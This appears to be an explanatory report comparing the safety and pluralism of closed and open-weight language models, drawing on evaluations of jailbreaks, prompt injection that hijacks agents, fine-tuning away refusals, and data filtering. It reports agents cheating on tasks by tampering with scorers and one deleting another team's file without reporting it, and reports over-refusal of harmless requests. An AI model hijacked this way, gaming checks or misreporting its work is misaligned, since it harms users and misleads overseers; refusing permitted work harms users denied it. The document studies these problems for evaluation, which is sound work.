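# Safety and pluralism in closed frontier models and open-weight models: what differs, why, and what it means for access

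## The two kinds of model and what is claimed about them

A large language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text and then writes new text, such as answers, essays and computer code. Companies release these models in two main ways. A closed frontier model is one at or near the top in capability that people can use only through its developer's service or a licensed host. The best known are Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Chinese companies make most of the strong ones, including Moonshot's Kimi, Z.ai's GLM, Alibaba's Qwen and the DeepSeek models, but Meta, OpenAI and Amazon have also released open weights.

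Many people believe that closed models are safer than open-weight models, and also fairer to people who disagree with one another or come from different cultures. The usual explanation is that developers of closed models curate their training data better, put stronger guardrails around their models and work harder on alignment, which is the effort to make a model behave as people intend. Some of these claims could be true and others false, and judging each one separately requires some knowledge of what the two kinds of model physically are.

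### What a download contains

A neural network consists of simple processing units joined in layers, and its weights are numbers that set how strongly one unit acts on another. Training adjusts these numbers until the outputs improve, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the *International AI Safety Report*. When training stops, the weights hold what the model has learned, and a file of them plus a little software is enough to produce answers. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger of these two open-weight models has 116.8 billion parameters and takes up 60.8 GiB, which fits on a single 80 GB processor. The smaller one runs on a machine with 16 GB of memory.

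When someone uses a hosted model, the company's software can screen the request and the answer, log both, and close the account. Someone who downloads a model runs it without that software in between. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains that a downloader can switch off any filter that came with the model, or fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset, without the developer seeing. The paper also reports that people have already produced thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

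A developer cannot recall an open-weight model after releasing it. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o. Outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version for everyone. If the same fault had appeared in OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which Casper and colleagues put at over 3 million downloads a month, OpenAI could have published a corrected file, but the copies already downloaded would not have changed.

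The same freedom has many good uses. A hospital can run a model on its own machines and keep patient records there. Speakers of a minority language can adapt a model that its developer never tuned for them, and outside researchers can study the model's internals as well as its answers.

The distinction between the two kinds is less sharp than their names suggest. Some closed developers sell fine-tuning as a service, and researchers used such services in several of the experiments that broke a model's safeguards by fine-tuning. Many people also use open-weight models without downloading them. Running one locally can take substantial computing power and expertise, according to *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026), and companies offer cheap hosted access to the same models. These hosts may or may not add their own guardrails. The term "open-weight"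 therefore covers only what anyone may do with the file, and the protections around each copy can differ.

An open-weight model is not necessarily open-source. Open-source software comes with its source code and a licence that lets people use, change and share it for any purpose. The rough equivalent for a language model would include the training code and the training data, or at least a full account of the data, and most developers of open-weight models publish neither. Some also attach restrictive licences, as Meta does with its Llama models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which includes the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative, the body behind the standard definition, asks for. Fully open models are the exception, though a Swiss public consortium has released weights, data and training code. Outsiders usually cannot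 inspect the training data of either closed or open-weight models, which makes claims about who curates data better hard to verify.

### Three places where developers shape behaviour

The work starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. Developers choose what goes into that corpus, and a model has trouble reproducing material they leave out. For the gpt-oss models, OpenAI removed harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, using filters it had built for GPT-4o.

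In post-training, the next stage, developers use worked examples and rewards to teach the model to follow instructions, refuse some requests and adopt a particular manner. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to refuse requests for illicit advice, among other things, and to keep refusing when users try to persuade them to comply.

Guardrails are the safeguards that a product adds outside the model's weights, such as a classifier that screens requests and answers, or monitoring of accounts. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with an interface, web access and content processing. OpenAI published a "model card" rather than a "system card" for gpt-oss because other developers would build the systems that use it. OpenAI warned those developers that they might need to add safeguards to match the protections in its own products.

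| Where | What the developer does | Does it travel with a download? | What a downloader can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Chooses and filters the text | Yes, as knowledge that the model has or lacks | Teach the missing knowledge by further training, which takes data, skill and money |
| Post-training | Trains refusals, instruction-following and manner | Yes, in the weights | Weaken or remove the refusals by fine-tuning |
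| Guardrails | Screens requests and answers, watches accounts | No, though a developer may publish a filter alongside | Leave them off, or build new ones |

A test that sends the same harmful request to a closed service and to a bare open-weight model may be comparing a whole system with a model alone. The result can still be useful because many downloaders run the bare model, but it cannot show that the closed developer trained its model better.

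### Measuring safety

Three measures recur in the research. The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that it declines, such as a question about how to "kill" a frozen computer process. The attack success rate is the share of adversarial attempts that produce the intended harmful behaviour. An attempt might be a disguised request, a long manipulative conversation or a hidden instruction in a web page that the model reads.

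None of these measures means much alone, since a model that refused everything would have a perfect refusal rate but be useless. Ordinary safety training can also make a model less useful. *PolicyAlign* (2026) reports that standard safety fine-tuning cut a small Qwen model's compliance with harmless but alarming-sounding requests from 94.4% to 81.6%, and its score on a mathematics test from 53.4 to 40.4. The paper's own training method left the mathematics score intact, at 54.2, which suggests that the loss comes from crude training and is avoidable.

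An attack success rate depends on how many attempts the attacker is allowed. Bengio and colleagues reproduce developers' figures for hidden-instruction attacks that allow ten attempts. If a single attempt works 5% of the time and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten works is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Two accurate reports on the same model could therefore give either 5% or 40%. With an open-weight model, an attacker can also fine-tune the model instead of prompting it. Casper and colleagues state without qualification that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo the safeguards of any model, and a test that only sends prompts does not cover this method.

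All three measures also depend on somebody having sorted requests into harmful and harmless, and people disagree about where that line is. *PluriHarms* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 150 prompts that lean towards borderline cases because, it argues, common practice treats disagreement between human raters as noise and averages it away. A high refusal rate shows that a model refuses what somebody has classified as harmful, and whose classification it follows is a question of pluralism.

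### Three kinds of pluralism

*Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three of the several meanings of "fair to differing views", and most later work uses its terms. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates all three with the question of whether a city should expand car-free streets.

Overton pluralism means presenting the whole range of reasonable views on a question in one answer. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas that a public finds acceptable at a given time. Formally, each question *x* has a set *W(x)* of reasonable answers, and the model should return the whole set. An answer is reasonable if it has some inconclusive evidence behind it or significant support in the population. For a question about car-free streets, a good answer would explain the case for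 expanding them broadly, for expanding them with exemptions, and for keeping current access. The hard part is deciding which answers belong in the set. If it is too wide, the model gives false balance to positions that do not merit it.

Steerable pluralism means that a model faithfully answers from a particular perspective when asked to. If a user asks for an answer that puts access for people with limited mobility first, the model should reason from that priority throughout and not return to its default opinion. A model asked to speak for a group may instead produce a stereotype that few members would recognise. Someone also has to decide which perspectives a model should refuse to adopt.

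Distributional pluralism means that a model's answers, over many repetitions, show the same spread of views as a chosen population. *P*(answer | question) should be about the same for the model as for the people. Suppose that 50% of residents want broad expansion, 30% want exemptions and 20% want no change. If a model is asked a thousand times to pick one option, it should pick them about 500, 300 and 200 times. Researchers who simulate surveys need this, but it suits people seeking advice poorly, because each would get one view at random. It also reproduces common opinions even where they are harmful.

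A model that succeeds at one of these may still fail at the others. An answer that lists every position doesn't show how many people hold each, and a model can match the overall shares while getting every group wrong. Wu and Bodhwani construct an example with two equally large groups, in which 80% of one group and 20% of the other favour an option. A model that swaps the two groups' figures still correctly reports 50% support overall, but it misrepresents both groups.

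### The claim as a chain

With these terms in hand, the common claim comes out as a chain of three steps:

1. Closed developers curate their data more, guard their models more and work harder on alignment.
2. Therefore their models are safer.
3. Therefore their models also treat differing views and cultures better.

The second step has reasonable support. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) tested 24 models in 904 scenarios that made it harder to behave well, for example by having a simulated user press the model to drop an accurate criticism. On a scale from 1 to 5, the closed models averaged 0.65 points more than the open ones. The chain predicts this gap, but the scenarios measure how models behave, not how much work went into them. However, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, came seventh, ahead of five closed models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. A single model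 is weak evidence, but this result fits the view that the developer's work matters more than the form of release.

Moving from the second step to the third requires a separate claim. Petrova and Burden tested honesty, safety, non-manipulation, robustness, corrigibility (accepting human correction) and scheming, none of which measures whether a model represents the views of people who disagree. The skills also differ. To refuse harmful requests, a model must distinguish them from acceptable ones and keep refusing under pressure, while to represent disagreement it must know what various people think and why, and state positions that the developer's own staff may dislike.

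Training a model for safety can even make it less pluralistic. Sorensen and colleagues measured the distance between models' answers to international opinion surveys and people's answers, before and after the models' alignment training. A distance of zero means the answers are spread identically across the options. For Google's Gemma 7B, the distance from American respondents rose from 0.36 to 0.52, and from Japanese respondents from 0.33 to 0.51. The distance rose after training in nearly every before-and-after pair they tested. The trained models concentrated their answers on a few options, while people's answers were more spread out. *PERSPECTRA* (2026) cites several other studies with similar results.

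Most of the models in that comparison were open-weight, and open-weight developers use the same kinds of post-training, so the result isn't an argument for open weights. The models are also small and old, and the result concerns only distributional pluralism. A model whose survey answers have narrowed may still have learned to present several positions when a user asks for advice. The result does show that pluralism can't be inferred from safety. Researchers therefore measure the two separately, using instruments such as the Artificial Analysis Safety Index for safety and OvertonBench for the range of views in an answer.

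### The capability lag

A difference in ability can also look like a difference in safety or fairness. Petrova and Burden cite earlier work showing that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with general capability, so a weaker model may look less safe merely because it is weaker.

On average, the best open-weight models are not much weaker than the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single capability score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average lag was four months, or 8 points, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag grows to six months under a stricter test, which requires the open-weight model's score to exceed the closed model's.

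Epoch gives two reasons why even that may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune harder for the public ones, and the leading closed companies do not always release their best models. The lag also varies by subject and by model. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer lag in cybersecurity. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

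The best open models trail the best closed ones by a few months, but a study may compare models released much further apart. Petrova and Burden's open group included Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released more than a year before the Claude model that ranked first. Age alone can make a large difference. Within OpenAI's closed line, GPT-4o scored 3.69 on their test and the much later GPT-5.2 scored 4.53, a gap of 0.84 points, compared with 0.65 between closed and open models.

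## How large the safety gap is

Researchers have reported safety gaps of more than ten to one between closed and open-weight models, but at least one test found almost no gap. Much of the disagreement comes from what each study did not control for. A model's age, its size, and whether it is tested through a service that screens every request can all affect its safety score, regardless of whether anyone can download it.

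### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A researcher can compare two services, each with its developer's guardrails switched on, or two sets of weights, with no guardrails on either. Comparing a service with weights lets the guardrails influence the result. For example, in its *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, the industry consortium MLCommons graded two Mistral models from late 2024 as "Fair" when it queried them through the ordinary API, the interface that lets other programs use a model, and "Good" once a filter checked their output.

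Model size also affects the measured gap. Open-weight developers publish many small models that can run on a laptop, so an average over open-weight models includes a lot of weak ones. Closed companies also sell small models, but studies of "frontier" systems usually pick the large ones.

Researchers can match open and closed models by release date or by ability, and the two comparisons can give different but correct answers because they address different questions. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found that it performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. Comparing DeepSeek V4 with its contemporary, GPT-5.5, would show which of today's models is safer, while comparing it with GPT-5 would better show whether open developers do less for safety at a given level of ability.

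Comparing Claude with a DeepSeek model also means comparing two companies with different budgets, operating under different countries' laws. Comparing closed and open-weight models of similar age from the same company, such as OpenAI, is a cleaner test.

None of the studies below holds all four things fixed. This is a problem only when someone uses the results to explain the gap. A hospital choosing between Claude through Anthropic's service and a bare copy of GLM on its own machines wants to compare exactly those two options, guardrails included.

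### Two of the widest gaps

One broad comparison measured how often each of 72 models, acting as a robotic health attendant, carried out instructions it should have refused. The median violation rate was 23.7% for the 26 proprietary models and 72.8% for the 46 open-weight models. The open-weight median was about three times as high, a gap of 49 percentage points.

The medians compare typical models from two groups that form in different ways. Anyone who has trained a model can publish it, and old weights stay available as long as somebody hosts a copy, whereas companies retire their old services. The typical open-weight model is therefore likely to be smaller and older than the typical closed one, and smaller and older models tend to do worse on safety tests. Some of the 49-point gap must come from size and age, apart from any difference in safety training. Measuring how much would require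 pairs of models matched for size and date. A hospital can choose the best of the 46 open-weight models, which may be far from the median.

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025 produced an even larger ratio. CAISI tested three DeepSeek models against four American ones: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. It sent them overtly malicious requests together with a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals. DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of the requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had planted to divert them from the user's task. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and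 passed on login credentials.

Size or age alone is unlikely to explain these figures. But CAISI grouped gpt-oss, an open-weight model, with the American models, so the evaluation compares DeepSeek with American companies. It is good evidence that DeepSeek's 2025 models had weak safeguards, but poor evidence about open-weight models in general. The White House had also directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and the Commerce Secretary announced the results as proof that "American AI dominates". This is a reason to look for other testers, though it does not make the 94% wrong.

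The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that safeguards did little to impede its evaluations of recent open-weight models, although DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused.

### GLM-5.2 under two tests

Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 in June 2026. CAISI and SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, both tested it that summer, and their results seem at first to conflict.

In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, similar to GPT-5.2 overall and to Anthropic's Opus 4.6 in cybersecurity. CAISI compared its safety with that of Opus 4.6, two later Opus models, GPT-5.5, and open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot. The comparison therefore includes at least one closed model with similar cybersecurity ability.

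CAISI began with 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a clearly stated malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI added whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best against it, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. CAISI then set ten tasks that involved developing working exploits for known software flaws, over as many as 300 turns, and measured how far each model got before it refused or a safeguard stopped it. GLM-5.2 never refused. It answered sensitive biological questions less often than the other Chinese models, but much more often and in more detail than the American ones.

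GLM-5.2's strongest result was its resistance to hijacking. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks on agents built on the model, and none succeeded. Against an automated search for attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. CAISI called the model's overall performance on safeguards and security "mixed".

CAISI tested the closed models with all the protections the public gets, including special classifiers where the developer uses them. It downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2 and ran them with no added protections, as someone hosting the model would. This put the open-weight model at a disadvantage. Where GLM-5.2 did worse, as on biology, some of the difference may come from the American companies' classifiers rather than their models, which makes the biology result weaker evidence about training. GLM-5.2's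 good result on hijacking is more impressive because the model had no outside protection.

SaferAI's findings sound much worse for Z.ai. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, which cites TechCrunch's reporting, GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive cyber or dual-use biology (knowledge that serves both legitimate research and attacks). Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it. ZURB, a design company that publishes a technology newsletter, adds that SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 through an API. If Z.ai ran that API, SaferAI compared two hosted services, and any guardrails Z.ai had in place blocked none of the tasks.

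Most of the conflict between CAISI's and SaferAI's results disappears when they are compared task by task. Both found that GLM-5.2 refused no requests to develop exploits. The refusals that CAISI saw came mainly from requests that stated a criminal purpose. GLM-5.2 seems to refuse people who announce an attack but help those who present similar work as an engineering task. CAISI reached much the same conclusion about requests for cyber offence that have no "overtly malicious framing".

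People disagree about whether a model should refuse such engineering tasks. Security teams write exploits to test their own systems and can't use a model that always refuses. Hugging Face, the company that hosts most open-weight models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos thinks people overstate this benefit, because attackers can change tactics in a week, while a hospital cannot. Neither model distinguished attackers from legitimate users. GLM-5.2's refusal rate of zero shows missing safeguards, while Opus 4.7's near-total refusal shows safeguards that also stop some legitimate users.

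CAISI tested no copies with the refusals removed, so it describes its findings as a lower bound on misuse.

Z.ai has since changed its practice somewhat. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that the company delayed releasing the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, by two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, and gave selected security partners access first.

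### Who did the refusing

The newest large comparison deliberately mixes services and model weights. *Toward a safer future*, published by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis on 1 December 2026, introduced the company's Safety Index, which covers 56 models and combines five evaluations. Four adapt the public tests FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench. Artificial Analysis built the fifth itself to check whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques.

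Artificial Analysis tested closed models through their developers' own services and ran open-weight models locally without safety classifiers, because this is how "a motivated actor" would approach each one. That makes sense, since nobody planning an attack would install a safety filter. Any gap on the index therefore reflects both training and guardrails. Artificial Analysis also examines refusals by the API and refusals by the model separately, and that breakdown is more useful than the overall ranking for judging which company trains its models better.

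*RefusalBench* tested 19 frontier models in May 2026 with identical prompts about biological research. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. A model's country of origin did not predict its refusal rate (p = 0.393), although the sample was small and included only one European model. The provider did predict it, and going through Anthropic's API multiplied the odds of a refusal by about 21.

Odds are refusals divided by answers. A model that refuses 20% of prompts has odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying those odds by 21 gives 5.25, or a refusal rate of 84%. The estimate is rough because many of the responses came from the same few models. When the researchers allowed for that, the plausible range for the multiplier widened to 5.7 to 77.6, and even the low end is a large effect.

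Of Anthropic's refusals, 99.8% carried the same reason code, which marks a safety-policy block. Refusals generated by the model itself would likely vary from request to request, so the researchers attribute the effect to the access path rather than the weights. If they are right, much of the caution that biologists meet when they use Claude comes from software around the model.

### Scores that reward refusal

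In biology, models that refuse dangerous requests at similarly high rates can differ widely in how often they refuse harmless ones. In *RefusalBench*, nine of the 19 models refused at least 95% of clearly dangerous prompts, but their refusal rates for harmless prompts ranged from 3% for xAI's closed Grok 4.20 to 91% for Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6. The benchmark includes 15 prompts that any model should refuse, and three of the 19 models failed to refuse even these.

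The benchmark's main measure, Youden's *J*, subtracts the second rate from the first:

*J* = (share of dangerous prompts refused) − (share of harmless prompts refused)

Grok 4.20 scores at least 92 points (95 − 3), while Kimi K2.6 can score at most 9 (100 − 91). Kimi refused nearly everything to do with biology, whereas Grok distinguished between the requests. Refusal rate alone hides this difference and makes the two look equally safe, or Kimi look safer. Neither model here fits the stereotype that open-weight models are permissive and closed ones are cautious.

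Artificial Analysis guards against this by pairing harmful requests with harmless ones about the same type of harm. Its score averages the share of harmful requests refused and the share of harmless ones answered, with more weight on refusals. The size of that extra weight can change which model ranks higher. In a hypothetical example using an ordinary weighted average, one model refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers 60% of harmless ones, while another refuses 85% and answers 95%. If refusals count double, the second model scores higher, 88 to 86. If they count triple, the first scores higher, 89 to 88. Both weightings are defensible, because someone worried about weapons would reasonably choose the heavier one and someone running a help desk would reasonably choose the lighter one.

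A ranking by the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US organisation that fights antisemitism, shows what can happen without such a check. The ADL scored models' answers by keywords. GPT-5 got 75, below the 84 for Microsoft's small open-weight model Phi-4. OpenAI's own gpt-oss-20b got 99 because it refused almost everything.

The ADL's scores favour open-weight models, but they don't show that these models are safer than GPT-5 or that OpenAI protects its open-weight models better than its closed ones. A scorer that looks for keywords can't reliably distinguish an answer that repeats a hateful claim from one that explains why the claim is false, and a model that declines to answer avoids this problem. Keyword scores that favoured closed models would be just as unreliable.

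Standard tests can also hide a gap. Ubicloud, a cloud vendor, compared Claude Opus 4.8 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and other open-weight models, and found near-parity on standard safety benchmarks. This finding needs confirmation before anyone relies on it, because Ubicloud has a commercial interest in the subject and used Claude Opus 4.8, the baseline model, to help run and write the study. The result is still plausible. Published benchmarks contain many openly harmful requests, the kind that GLM-5.2 mostly refused in CAISI's test. If every recent model refuses such requests, a benchmark made up of them will show parity even if the models differ on harder tasks.

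### Cheating on ordinary tasks

So far "safety" has meant refusing to help people do harm, but an agent can also cause harm by doing an innocent job badly. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes cheating in this test as tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crossing a boundary the agent should respect. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared file store, deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

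Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios, with five repetitions of each variant.

| Models | Kind | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | Closed | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 4.1% each |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | Closed | 14.1% |
| Google's Gemini 4 models | Closed | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Four open-weight models | Open-weight | 16.6% to 44.1% |
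| xAI's Grok 4.7 | Closed | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | Closed | 62.8% |

News reports on the tracker differed about which models did worst. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, said in the headline that open models fared worst. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reported that open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, but that two closed models were worse. On cheating, the second report is the accurate one. The open-weight models did poorly as a group, with all four in the lower part of the table and the seven lowest rates all belonging to OpenAI and Anthropic models. But the two models that cheated most are closed, and the best open-weight model cheated less (16.6%) than Google's closed Gemini 4 Hydrogen (18.6%).

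This test comes closer than most of the others to comparing the weights alone. A classifier that screens for harmful requests has little to block when the request is to tidy up some files, so the differences probably come mainly from training. Rates can differ greatly even within one company. Among Google's closed models, Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Anthropic's rate fell from 14.1% for Opus 5 to 4.1% for Opus 5.5. Four open-weight models are too few to judge the whole category, and the margins of error are wide. The range for Opus 5.5, for example, is 1.2% to 7.8%.

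The ranking changes again when attackers are involved. Gray Swan also tests indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Google's newest Gemini models were among the most resistant. Against Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded in 94.3% of cases. The same model was the easiest of 24 to break in Gray Swan's public contest in November 2026, where 11.4% of attempts on it succeeded. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest to break, with 0.3% of attempts succeeding.

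Closed models differ from each other as much when the attacker wants help with weapons or hacking. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the nonprofit FAR.AI reported that the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under $300.

Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers and ranks some of their models. It says it pays for the public tests itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy.

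### How much open-weight models differ

Arena, a company that grew out of a Berkeley research project and ranks models by users' votes, published a safety ranking of 15 open-weight models on 3 December 2026. The ranking measures how much open-weight models differ in safety, but it cannot measure the gap between open-weight and closed models because Arena has not yet run the test on closed ones.

Arena picked 735 dangerous requests out of 180,000 real conversations, covering cyberattacks, scams and invasions of privacy. It gave each model every request five times. The models worked as agents in a sandbox with no internet connection, and other models judged whether they had really helped. According to 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), the models complied in about 15% of runs on average. Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, complied in 3.6%, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro in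 8.4% and MiniMax's M3.1 Flash in 44.2%. The highest rate was about twelve times the lowest. The ratio between DeepSeek and the American models in CAISI's jailbreak test was similar, but all the models in Arena's test are open-weight.

Nationality doesn't explain the spread either. Thinking Machines and Nvidia are both American, but Thinking Machines' open-weight model came first in Arena's ranking and Nvidia's came last in Gray Swan's contest.

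Repeating a request raised the risk, but by less than it would if each attempt were independent. If each run of M3.1 Flash had an independent 44.2% chance of compliance, the model would comply at least once in five runs with about 95% of requests (1 − 0.558⁵). Arena observed 68.3%. The model refused nearly a third of the requests all five times and complied repeatedly with others, so its weakness lies in particular kinds of request. People often estimate the danger from a persistent attacker by extrapolating from a single-attempt rate as if attempts were independent, which would overstate the danger here. The calculation covers only repetition of the same request. An attacker who rewords it each time might succeed more often.

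Across the 15 models, compliance was higher for scams (18.9%) than for cyberattacks (11.6%). Agents that began by using a tool went on to comply in 26.9% of runs, compared with 2.1% for agents that began by replying in words. In 29.5% of cases, an agent that eventually refused had already taken some action. A test based only on the final answer would count those cases as safe, which is a problem for anyone who applies refusal rates from chat to agents.

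### What the studies support together

A typical open-weight model, downloaded and run without added safeguards, helps with harmful work more readily than Claude or GPT does through its maker's service. Results from CAISI, UK AISI, SaferAI and the health-attendant study all point this way, although they come from different tasks and often different models. An attacker can widen the gap further by fine-tuning the weights.

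The safety gap between closed and open-weight models varies too much with the type of request for a single average to be useful. When a user states a harmful purpose, a good open-weight model now refuses most of the time, and the gap can be small. The gap is widest for work that could help either a defender or an attacker, because the strictest closed services refuse many of these requests, including some from legitimate users.

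The developer also seems to matter at least as much as whether a model is open or closed. OpenAI and Anthropic lead most of these tests, and some results that people credit to "closed models" are specific to those two companies. Google's and xAI's closed models sometimes do worse than the better open-weight ones. Buyers can therefore infer rather little about how a model behaves as an agent just from knowing that it is closed.

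How much of the gap lies in the models themselves remains poorly measured. A straightforward experiment could measure it by sending the same harmful and harmless requests to a closed model with its outside guardrails off and to an open-weight model of similar ability. CAISI already had versions of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with those guardrails disabled for its capability tests on GLM-5.2, but it switched the guardrails back on to test safeguards.

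## Data curation: what is filtered out and what is taught

When a closed model runs without its outside guardrails, only its training limits what it will do, as with any downloaded model. That training uses two kinds of data. The pretraining corpus contains trillions of tokens (words and word fragments), and developers make it safer mainly by leaving material out. The post-training data are far smaller, and curating them means deciding what counts as good behaviour and who judges it. The claim that closed developers have "better-curated data" could refer to either kind, and the public evidence for it is weak in both cases.

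### How filtering works

Before filtering training data, developers must decide what a model should not learn. Most dangerous fields are also useful, and a paper on how flu mutates as it spreads between mammals could help a vaccine laboratory as well as a terrorist. Much of the research therefore concentrates on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, where misuse could kill very many people. Researchers also need a safe way to measure what a model has learned, so many use WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is close to weapons knowledge but harmless in itself. Others test filtering on medical knowledge instead, because small models learn enough of it for tests to detect the loss.

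The developer then has to find the unwanted text among hundreds of millions of documents, so the detector must be cheap to run. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, compared six detectors at Anthropic, ranging from a list of suspicious names to Claude 3.5 Sonnet working from written rules. Sonnet did best on a set of test documents, with an F1 score of 0.96 out of 1. F1 combines the share of harmful documents that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Sonnet was too expensive to run on a whole corpus, but a much smaller model trained for the job scored 0.94. When the researchers added Sonnet as a second step after the small model, the filtered data produced a model with slightly more weapons-related knowledge than no filtering at all. They suspect that their test documents, which Claude had written,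 were too unlike real pretraining documents.

The simplest way to handle flagged text is to drop the whole document, but this also discards harmless text. A biology textbook might be removed because of one chapter. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, instead replaced individual tokens with a blank marker, aiming for a model that had learned biology but not medicine. At their largest size, 1.8 billion parameters, document filtering left the model as weak on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computing power. Token filtering left it as weak as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000. The filtered models scored around chance on medical exams and were not noticeably worse in other subjects.

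Finally, the developer checks what the model has lost, usually by training two models on equal amounts of text, one of them filtered, and testing both on the target subject, related harmless subjects and general ability. Chen and colleagues' filter cut accuracy on weapons-related questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss elsewhere. They call this a 33% reduction because they count only accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing, and (33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 0.33. But the unfiltered model was only 8.7 points better than guessing, so the result is weak evidence about a frontier model that has learned far more. The researchers also do not say that any released Claude model was trained on data filtered this way.

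### The Deep Ignorance experiments

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested filtering more thoroughly. The team, mainly from the nonprofit EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens.

Their filter has two stages. The first checks documents against a list of technical terms, which was compiled by a Llama model from 24,453 documents on the target subject. About 92% of the pretraining documents passed this stage. In the second stage, a small classifier checks the documents that did not pass and keeps the harmless ones, using less than 1% of the computing power used for training. To be cautious, the team used only the word list for the main pretraining stage, which discarded 8.42% of documents, many of them harmless. In the short final training stage, they trained one model with the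 classifier and one without. The classifier reduced the share of documents discarded in that stage from 9.36% to 4.96%.

Someone who always picks the longest answer on WMDP-Bio gets 46% right, so the team dropped questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. It also built a second test in which a model rates each answer without seeing the alternatives. The filtered models did no better than chance on this test. The filtering did not appear to reduce their abilities outside biology.

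The team then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of biology text over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this training, whereas attackers had consistently undone earlier safeguards within several hundred steps. Harmless fine-tuning can also undo some safeguards. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes harmful material. A company that adapted a model protected by circuit breaking to its own documents could therefore remove the safeguard by accident.

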